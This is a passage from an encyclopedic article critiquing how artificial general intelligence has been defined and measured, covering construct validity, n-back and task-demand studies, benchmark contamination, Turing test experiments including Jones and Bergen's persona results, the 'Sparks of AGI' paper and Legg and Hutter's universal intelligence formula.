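# Methodological criticisms of attempts to define and measure artificial general intelligence

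## What a valid test of general intelligence has to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would match or exceed people at the great majority of cognitive tasks. Since 1950, researchers have proposed many ways to define and test for it, including conversation games, mathematical formulas, puzzle collections, adapted IQ tests and measures of paid work. Critics have objected to the methods of nearly all these proposals. Some objections are about the scores themselves, but most are about what the scores mean. Psychologists faced the same problem with human tests decades ago, and critics of AI tests have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

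### The term and its rival definitions

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on future arms races. Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, meant machines that at least equal the human brain in speed and complexity, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They had to be able to replace people at jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

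The phrase became common by another route. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI and wanted something less controversial than their working title, "Real AI". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls emailing friends for ideas. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book appeared in 2005, and Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only later. (Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the mid-20th century, without giving an example.)

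Goertzel had doubts about the term "artificial general intelligence" from the start, because he thought that no real system is wholly general and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is outside abstract mathematics. Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

Definitions of AGI have multiplied. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, lists several. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind proposed five levels of skill in 2023. Other definitions set an economic threshold, either $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy. These definitions require measuring different things. A company might earn $100 billion from a system that only wrote software, while a system that passed every psychological test might sell badly. A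 test score can't settle whether AGI has arrived unless someone specifies which definition the test measures.

### Working memory, from idea to number

In psychology, a construct is an attribute that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as reasoning or general intelligence. Its operationalisation is the set of concrete tasks and scoring rules that testers choose to stand for it. Testers first need to decide which attribute they mean, a step that is easy to skip because one word often covers several ideas. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer wants to know whether a model will get the sums right in a product, while a cognitive scientist wants to compare the model with human thinking, so a test that suits one purpose may be useless for the other.

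Working memory shows how much can go wrong in measuring an ability. In people, it keeps intermediate results available while they work on a problem, and it is best known for its small capacity. A language model can look back at all the text in front of it each time it produces a word, so it may have no small store to measure. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) warn against assuming that it has one.

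Researchers usually measure working memory with the n-back task. An experimenter presents letters one at a time, and the participant says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. Gong and colleagues gave the task to GPT-3.5 in 2024, saw performance fall sharply between 1-back and 3-back, and concluded that the model had a capacity limit of about three, much like a person's.

Hu and Lewis reran the experiment on eight models, with 50 sequences of 24 letters for each version. They asked the models to name the earlier letter as well as judge the match, so that wrong answers would show what the model had been doing. All eight were perfect at 1-back. At 2-back, four named the right letter at most 15% of the time, GPT-3.5 managed 51%, and Llama 3.1 70B managed 99%. The worst performer, Qwen 1.5 14B, was doing 1-back throughout, almost without error. A person who did that would have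 misunderstood the instructions. Even with short practice sequences and immediate correction, Qwen failed to give two right answers in a row in ten attempts. The low scores therefore came at least partly from misunderstanding the task, which is a confound, meaning a factor other than the intended ability that raises or lowers the score.

The models with middling performance are harder to interpret. Gemma 2 27B began correctly but drifted into 1-back about halfway through each sequence, and it drifted further when the experimenters inserted 1-back answers into its history. Hu and Lewis treat this as a failure to maintain the task instructions, separate from memory capacity. But on some accounts, maintaining instructions is part of working memory, so the drift would be a real symptom of a working memory limit. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it depends on how working memory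 is defined.

Llama 3.1 70B got four defensible scores on the same 10-back task, depending on how its answers were scored and whether it saw worked examples first. Without the examples, it scored 72% on same-or-different judgements and 57% on naming the right letter. When Hu and Lewis first gave it worked examples of every version from 1-back upwards, the scores rose to 85% and 72%. Each sequence contains eight matches, so a system that answered "different" every time would get two thirds of the same-or-different judgements right.

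Comparing models with people adds another difficulty, because the same task may not measure the same ability in both. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 human tasks, including n-back, and compared the results with published human data. The models did better than people at repeating nine digits forwards (75% against 33%) and much worse at repeating three digits backwards (61% against 96%). However, the earlier digits stayed visible to the models, which also had no time limit. Hou and colleagues therefore do not treat the scores as estimates of memory capacity. This seems right, since a test-taker who can still see the digits does not need to remember them.

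### Kinds of evidence

Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the intended construct. There are several kinds of evidence, and a test can have strong evidence of one kind and weak evidence of another.

A test has content validity if its tasks sample the whole construct, not just the part that is easy to score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a benchmark for "agentic tool use" that counts only successful calls to other software, and so leaves out much of what using a tool involves.

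Convergent validity means that scores agree with other measures of the same construct. If two reasoning tests rank the same twenty models in opposite orders, at least one of them is not measuring reasoning. Discriminant validity means that scores do not track things the construct excludes. If reasoning scores rose and fell with models' recall of sports results, the test would be partly measuring that recall. Discriminant validity is awkward to apply to general intelligence because psychologists infer a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind many test scores, from correlations between tests of different abilities.

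Most buyers and regulators care mainly about predictive validity. A coding test has it if the scores predict how many of a model's changes a software team will later accept. METR's David Rein told Science News that passing the bar exam or medical boards offers few guarantees of expert performance in messy real conditions.

A test is reliable if its results are consistent across repeated runs, samples of questions or graders. If a model scored 80% on Monday and 60% on Tuesday on the same questions, it would have no dependable score to interpret. A test needs reliability, but reliability is easier to achieve than validity. Caban cites a review of ten benchmarks for AI agents in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. Because the scoring rule was fixed, it gave the same wrong result on those tasks every time.

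Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same construct in the same way in two populations. A vocabulary test may give some indication of how readily a child learns, but for a model trained on much of the internet, the same test may mostly reflect what was in the text. Invariance is important for AGI because many proposals start from human psychology. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, for instance, is a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists derived from correlations among people's scores, and machine scores need not correlate in the same way.

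Hou and colleagues looked for such sorting by placing their 13 tasks in five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, according to where the tasks came from in psychology. They then left out one family of models at a time and tried to predict its scores from patterns in the other families' scores. If the groups reflected real abilities in the models, a model's results on the other tasks in a group should have improved the prediction. The groups did not reliably do better than randomly drawn groups of the same sizes. This falls short of a formal test of invariance, and several tasks changed considerably when the researchers turned them into text. Still, the result puts the burden of proof on anyone who applies a human scheme of abilities to machines.

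Test evidence has to be judged against a specific claim, because the same test can support one claim and fail to support another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, considers a model that does well on legal questions. The model could be described as capable of general legal reasoning, or as able to answer legal questions when given the relevant text. Both descriptions fit every question on the test equally well, so adding more questions of the same type would not show which is correct. They differ on whether the model could find and cite current law for a client.

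Claims about general ability usually depend on several such inferences. A test score is treated as evidence of reasoning, reasoning as evidence of professional competence, and competence as a reason to deploy the system. Reynolds argues that even when each inference has its own evidence, the final conclusion may be unsupported, because one study may have tested a bare model and the next a product with search tools and a human reviewer.

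### Competence, performance and task demands

A low score can mislead as well as a high one. Competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion, a distinction that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Noam Chomsky's work of 1965. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons of humans and machines should respect this distinction. As *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) summarises his argument, testers present tasks to people and machines differently, and the difference can hide what either can do.

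A test's task demands are all the things a test-taker must be able to do to succeed, including things the test is not meant to measure. Developmental psychologists know well that these extra, or auxiliary, demands can hide what someone knows. Infants of six to nine months will look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss their understanding. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish auxiliary demands from plain difficulty. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the sums harder, while word problems add reading as an auxiliary demand.

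Hu and Frank tested whether auxiliary demands hurt weaker models more, as they hurt younger children more. They gave 13 openly available models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), more and less demanding tests of the same ability.

For two kinds of reasoning, the demanding version required the model to write an answer, and the easier one compared the probabilities it assigned to each of a fixed set of answers. One item asks for the price of a coat, given that someone pays $13 for the coat and a chair, and that the chair is $10 dearer. Many people first think of $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. A model passed the easier version if it gave $1.50 the higher probability, even if it would have written a different answer. For word prediction and grammar, the demanding version was a question in words, such as which of two sentences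 was more grammatical. The easier version measured the model's probabilities directly.

The difference between the two versions, which Hu and Frank call the demand gap, tended to shrink as models grew. The effect of model size on the gap was statistically significant for analogical reasoning (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, more narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for problems like the coat and chair. In the Pythia family, the gap was roughly the same at every size. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten stages of its training, and the less demanding methods revealed abilities earlier.

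The result has limits, most of which Hu and Frank acknowledge. They define "demand" informally. West and colleagues had found the reverse pattern, with models better at producing answers than at choosing among them, perhaps because the wrong options in that study were designed to be tempting. The method also requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so Hu and Frank could not test closed commercial systems.

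These were small models by the standards of late 2026, and later work suggests that this problem fades as models grow. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares direct probabilities with prompted judgements of grammar in Google's Gemma 3 models. In the languages with the most resources, the gap falls from 0.473 at 1 billion parameters to 0.070 at 27 billion. The problem has not vanished, however. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2026 finding that a base model unable to answer a test about false beliefs in the required format can still show the relevant competence in its probabilities. For the strongest current systems, other demands are more likely to be a concern, such as having to work through the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory.

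Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every failure as proof of a missing ability. Correcting for this mistake can go too far, because which demands count as auxiliary depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator can fairly ignore a model's trouble with instructions when asking whether it represents English grammar, but not when asking whether it could do an office job, because following instructions is much of the job. A defender of AGI who explains away each failure as a matter of format also needs to specify what the system is supposed to be able to do.

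### Contamination

A system can succeed on a test for reasons other than the ability being tested. The most familiar is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the system's training data. A contaminated score may reflect recall rather than reasoning. This problem is especially serious for tests of general intelligence, which are supposed to show how a system handles unfamiliar problems.

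It is also hard for outsiders to rule out that a model has learned the answers to a test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done unusually well on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Science News reported that it solved more than a quarter of them. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which the research group Epoch AI produced, and had access to the data while developing o3. Branford and Kraft add that the two organisations kept their partnership quiet until the announcement and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This does not show that o3 had learned the answers, but outsiders had no way to check.

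Contamination can happen without anyone copying a question. Developers who spend years trying to improve scores on one popular test will keep the methods that suit it, and the test gradually becomes practice material. The common defences are to hold some questions back, generate new ones, and compare scores on old and new questions of the same kind. Researchers who made this comparison for GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school maths problems, found that scores dropped significantly on the new questions.

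### How ordinary benchmarks measure up

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of these problems so far, makes that comparison. It began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, first tested on 50 papers that people had already labelled, cut them to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring method, and the paper's conclusions.

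Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned ideas with no settled meaning, such as "harmlessness". As a result, only about four in ten papers gave a widely agreed definition. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to luck. Slightly more than half (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, meaning the scores of a stated sample of people on the same tasks under stated conditions.

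The review's percentages are best treated as approximate. When second reviewers recoded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review and covers language-model benchmarks from coding to medical exams, so it is better evidence of the field's general habits than of problems with AGI tests in particular. But if researchers often fail to define even a single skill, a test of general intelligence needs strong evidence of validity before anyone quotes its score.

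### Questions for any proposed test

1. What do the testers say they are measuring, and is the definition sharp enough for two people to agree on what would count against it?
2. Which tasks stand for it? What else do those tasks require, and could the system have seen them before?
3. Against whom do the testers compare the system? Experts, students and paid online volunteers can produce very different human baselines.
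4. Under what conditions did each side work? Time limits, practice, number of attempts, tools and the harness can all move a score.
5. How do the testers combine the results? An average has compensability, meaning that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, so a brilliant mathematician with no long-term memory may come out looking ordinary. A cognitive profile, with a separate score for each ability, keeps the weakness in view but gives no single verdict.

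## The Turing test and the "Sparks of AGI" study

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence in 1950 but left open most of the questions that a valid test has to answer. In his imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2023, a Microsoft Research team took a looser approach in "Sparks of AGI". They spent months giving unusual tasks to GPT-4, then OpenAI's new language model, and concluded from its answers that it could be viewed as an early version of AGI. Both methods rely on the impression a system's writing makes on people, so the results depend heavily on who those people are and what they expect.

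### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. He thought it absurd to settle it by how people use the words, since that would amount to an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass as the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as before.

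Typing keeps appearance and voice out of the game, and the interrogator can raise almost any subject. Turing's examples include a sonnet, a chess position and a sum. His imaginary player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives a total that is 100 too low. A machine that gave the right total at once would reveal that it was a machine. Turing conceded that a machine might think in some very different way and lose for that reason, but he said this would not matter if a machine could be built that played the game well anyway. He therefore treated a pass as evidence of intelligence, but did not treat a failure as evidence against it.

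Turing did not fix the details of his test. The player who helps the judge is a woman at the start of his paper and a man in a later restatement. Most later testers have dropped the contest between the sexes and asked judges to tell a machine from a person. The AI researchers Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), point out that this changes the judge's task, because someone trying to tell a man from a woman is not looking for a machine.

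Turing described the judge only as "average". The numbers people often quote as his pass mark come from his forecast that, in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personalised version of the game, notes that this forecast is separate from the test. In the test itself, the machine has to mislead the interrogator as often as the man did in the original game, and nobody can know that rate without running the original game. Later writers have specified different conditions. Hayes and Ford set a ten-minute limit and have the machine succeed 70% of the time, whereas in Turing's forecast 70% was the interrogator's maximum success rate. The philosopher Ned Block suggests an hour.

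### What passing or failing would show

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that no conversation test, however long, could establish intelligence. He imagined a machine that only looks things up. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Suppose a huge team of programmers listed every one in which one side's replies all made sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and it continues this way until the hour is up. It would always reply sensibly, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. In modern testing terms,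 the machine is totally contaminated, since all its replies were stored before the test began.

Nobody could build such a machine, because on the rough count that Block discusses, the list would run to 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible. He also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes this and argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings.

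Block's argument has less force as a practical warning. A machine that can't store every possible conversation has to do more than look up answers to get through a long and varied one, but the shorter and more predictable the conversation, the less it has to do. Block's real example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that imitates a psychotherapist. It looks for key words such as "father" and turns the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thought judges could also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical.

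Hayes and Ford objected to the Turing test's experimental design. A machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference, and psychology students learn early not to design studies that depend on finding no difference. A pass could mean that the machine is intelligent, or that the judge was not clever enough to ask revealing questions. Deciding between these explanations requires deciding which questions are revealing, and that reopens the argument about intelligence that Turing had hoped to avoid.

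We also learn little when a machine fails the test. Hayes and Ford argue that a man who seemed unfeminine in 10% of what he said would almost always lose the original game, so the result would not show how close he had come. A machine with superhuman skills in some areas and odd gaps in others would also lose, however useful it was. To win, it would have to conceal its inhuman talents and persuade the judge that its human rival was the machine. Hayes and Ford call the product of such a test "an artificial con artist". They add that half of all people would fail, since the judge has to call one player a machine. That is true only when the players are equally convincing, as they would be if the machine were successful.

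The complaint about partial progress is fairly easy to address. Testers can run hundreds of games, report how often each machine wins, and include a deliberately weak program for comparison. The problem with the judges is harder to address.

### Personas and low expectations

The first Loebner Prize contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who served as a referee, describes it critically in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organisers knew that no program of the time could cope with an open conversation, so they limited each player to one topic and forbade judges to use "trickery or guile". They recruited ten judges without special expertise in computing through a newspaper advertisement. Equipment failures then cut the number of human players from four to two, and the organisers shortened each conversation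 from about 15 minutes to about seven to meet press deadlines.

Joseph Weintraub's program won the contest, and five of the ten judges classed it as human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation". Much of the time it repeated the judge's words with the pronouns swapped, often ungrammatically, but a judge expecting whimsy could take nonsense for a joke. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times, but the rules forbade both.

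Shieber named the trick "PARRY's finesse", after a program by Kenneth Colby that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of PARRY and of real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart, because people expect evasive and disconnected answers from a paranoid patient. Three of the Loebner judges also made the opposite mistake and took Cynthia Clay, who was discussing Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one did so because she knew more than seemed humanly possible.

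Shieber concluded that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design ruled out any useful result. Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that people had discussed Turing's test for decades without trying it, and that he mainly wanted to develop the test itself. His reply has some merit, because the weakness of the restricted rules was much easier to see once a program had exploited them. The organisers dropped the restrictions in 1995.

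A persona again helped a program fool judges in 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations at the Royal Society in London. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. Judges could attribute gaps in his knowledge to his age and strange English to its not being his first language, while the same mistakes would have exposed a program posing as an educated adult. The announcement also treated Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time as a pass mark, which meant the machine needed to fool only 30% of them.

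### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Large language models made the Turing test worth running again. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an online two-party version, in which an interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. With its best prompt, GPT-4 was judged human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. ELIZA, a much older program, was judged human in 22%, slightly more often than GPT-3.5. Two-party results are difficult to interpret, however, because an interrogator can judge every partner human or every partner a machine.

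Jones and Bergen then ran a three-party experiment, releasing the results in 2025 and publishing them in a journal the next year as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human "witness". The interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Machine replies arrived after a short delay that depended on their length. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

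The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts each. In the "no-persona" prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also supplied background, including the human players' instructions and recent news. In the "persona" prompt, they added instructions to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA.

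The table gives each system's win rate, which is how often interrogators picked it as the human instead of the real person. Random guessing would produce 50%.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
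| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. Both models passed in both groups when given the persona. Since careless or unskilled interrogators could also produce this result, the study included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators picked the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time, which shows that they could detect a program from the 1960s, a fairly low standard for a judge. The Goostman result also looks less impressive in comparison, since ELIZA's win rate among the Prolific participants was 27%, close to the 30% mark.

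Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which is odd evidence that they could not tell it from a person. If they had noticed no difference, they would have picked it about half the time. They did notice a difference, but they took it as a sign that the machine was human.

### What the prompt effect means

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without the persona prompt and 73% with it. The prompt described how the model should come across, including its shyness and use of slang. Because a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, these instructions did not improve its trained knowledge or reasoning ability. If the win rate measured general intelligence, instructions about style would have roughly doubled the model's intelligence.

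Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA on the Turing test, even though it could write computer programs and answer questions on almost any subject, while ELIZA could do little more than rearrange sentences. A measure of intelligence should score GPT-4o far higher than ELIZA.

The interrogators' behaviour helps to explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts concerned linguistic style, such as a typing error. Not knowing something could make a witness seem more human. Turing's rules allow questions on nearly any subject, but a test covers only what its interrogators choose to ask, and these interrogators mostly did not ask anything intellectually difficult.

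One could argue that the low scores without a persona are misleading, because companies train chatbots to be polite, well-informed assistants, and that manner gives them away. On this view, having to drop the manner unprompted is an auxiliary demand, like the instructions that some models misunderstood in Hu and Lewis's memory experiment, and the persona prompt merely removes it. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 *can* imitate a person. It works less well for general intelligence, because working out how to seem human is a large part of the intellectual challenge of Turing's game, and the researchers did that part themselves. They chose the persona after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, so what passed was a model using a strategy that people had written for it. Bergen said in UC San Diego's press release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*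 (2026) that the models may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

Jones and Bergen say that the result raises questions about how well the test measures intelligence, and they do not present it as proof of intelligence. They defend the test because it is interactive and adversarial, so people can follow up any weakness they suspect, whereas a fixed set of questions may reward memorisation. They also propose a different construct, substitutability, which is whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. Substitutability matters for fraud and for some jobs, and the experiment is much better evidence of it than of intelligence. The prompted score is the relevant one for substitutability, since a fraudster can write a persona prompt too.

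### Longer games and other judges

The five-minute limit may have affected the results, since interrogators did better against LLaMa in longer games, so Jones and Bergen ran a further study in which every game lasted 15 minutes. They recruited 205 Prolific participants, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which also reached a pass rate of at least 50%. This answers the objection that the games were too short, at least for games of up to 15 minutes. But because the model was different, the study is not a replication of the original 73% result, and nobody can now check that figure on the same model unless OpenAI restores it.

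Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran longer games in Finnish, with no time limit and lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because Finnish is far less common than English in training data and its formal and everyday forms differ markedly. Instead of writing the prompt themselves, they gave the model the same description of the experiment that the human players received and asked it to write its own instructions for playing the part, adding only a rule that kept its answers about as long as the human's.

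Of the 36 judges who finished, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. The model passed by the researchers' criterion. This result weakens Bergen's suggestion that models need people to tell them how to seem human, although it comes from a newer model in a different set-up.

The sample is small for a test that a machine passes when the judges' verdicts do not differ significantly from chance. The margin of error in the published figures is wide enough to include judges being right about twice as often as they were wrong. With few enough judges, almost any machine could pass by this rule. The test also included no weak program, such as ELIZA, to show what the judges could detect.

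The judges' reasons are more informative than the passing result. Judges who relied on linguistic clues, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right, while those who asked about personal memories and feelings did somewhat better. People seem to trust slang as a human trait, and models seem to produce it easily. The American persona prompt had also called for slang.

Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game tests whether a player can pass as a member of a particular social world. Sociologists have long used it this way with people. In one earlier study, Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had difficulty passing as majority Finns, which nobody would take as a sign of low intelligence. In another, a language model got the slang and facts of rock climbing right but could not talk convincingly about fear. Such results suggest that a pass with one combination of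 machine, prompt, judges and subject may not carry over to another.

Researchers can extend the Turing test beyond conversation to cover more abilities. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, including captioning images, associating words and estimating colours. The score still depends on resembling people, so an AI that was much better than people at finding objects in a picture could score badly.

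### "Sparks of AGI"

The Microsoft study had none of these controls. Fourteen researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck had early access to GPT-4 through Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and in March 2023 they published a long paper full of examples of what it could do. Unlike the judge in the imitation game, who does not know which player is the machine, the researchers knew throughout that they were testing one. For most of their examples, they also had no human baseline or weaker program like ELIZA to compare it with.

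"Sparks of AGI" takes its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 academics. The statement describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. It was written about people, sets no tasks or thresholds, and does not specify whether a system that lacks one of these abilities still counts as intelligent. This was a practical problem for assessing GPT-4, which could learn from experience only within a conversation because its parameters did not change as people used it. GPT-4 was also weak at planning, as the researchers acknowledged. The word "sparks" let them claim that GPT-4 met part of the definition without specifying how much was enough.

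The best-known example is a drawing of a unicorn. The researchers asked a text-only version of GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The result was crude but recognisable. They repeated the request over about a month while OpenAI was refining the model, and the drawings improved. They also removed the horn from an altered version of the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did in the right place. That is better evidence than the drawing alone, since a model that had memorised a picture would have struggled to repair a changed one. But it is still a single case. The paper does not report how many other animals the researchers tried, if any, or how often the model failed, and readers cannot work out a success rate from examples chosen because they were striking.

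The critical essay *Sparks of AGI dazzle computer scientists* explains that the researchers thought standard benchmarks were probably in the model's training data, which might have included the whole internet. They preferred to invent new, difficult tasks and probe the answers, as a psychologist might in an interview. Their paper includes some benchmark scores, mainly for coding and mathematics, but its case for AGI rests on the examples.

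New tasks are a sensible response to contamination, but they can be tested formally. The team could have written several hundred new problems, fixed the scoring in advance and reported every result. A task that seems new to the person who invents it may also resemble examples in the model's training data. OpenAI had not disclosed that data, so readers could not search it for similar drawings or puzzles.

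In a column that also appeared in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, objected mainly that OpenAI had revealed nothing about GPT-4's architecture or training set. He accused OpenAI and Microsoft of substituting press releases for science. He also thought that GPT-4 had much the same weaknesses as earlier models, including unreliability and invented facts. Later models have gone far beyond GPT-4, so the dispute over its weaknesses is dated, but the complaint about evidence still applies.

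Outsiders could not repeat the examples on the same system, because the researchers had used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained further before releasing it to the public. Bubeck said in a talk that the model's unicorn drawings got worse as OpenAI trained it to be safer. If someone outside Microsoft got a poor unicorn, the original result might have been lucky, or the model might just have changed.

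"Sparks of AGI" was more cautious than its title suggests. It acknowledged that its approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of rigorous scientific evaluation. It also said that GPT-4 did not show human-like patterns of intelligence, as the technology news site The Decoder reported. That caveat is hard to reconcile with the paper's use of a definition taken from human psychology. If GPT-4's pattern of abilities differs from that of humans, its success at a few impressive tasks is a poor guide to its other abilities.

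## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter tried to avoid the human judgement that the Turing test and "Sparks of AGI" rely on. They defined intelligence as a mathematical quantity that a machine, an animal or a person could have. Critics have mostly liked the idea but objected to how much weight the formula gives each problem. Attempts to turn it into a practical test produced an awkward result in 2011, when 20 people from a university department scored slightly lower than a simple learning program.

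### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter began with psychologists' definitions of intelligence, most of which describe an individual pursuing goals in an environment it does not fully know and must adapt to. They summarized these definitions by saying that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

For Legg and Hutter, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. It should always guess one head if the coins are fair, but a good agent will notice if they are biased and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem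 or test fits this scheme.

Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't explain a goal in words to a dog, or to most of the machines of 2007. They acknowledge a drawback that animal researchers know well. An agent may do badly because it cannot solve the task or because it has not worked out what the task is, as when language models misunderstood Hu and Lewis's memory test.

Legg and Hutter combined results from infinitely many environments into one score, so they could not give every environment equal weight. They gave simpler environments more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The correct answer on an IQ test is 10, so these tests already measure a preference for simple explanations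 as part of intelligence.

The full definition is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- μ (mu) is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
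- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

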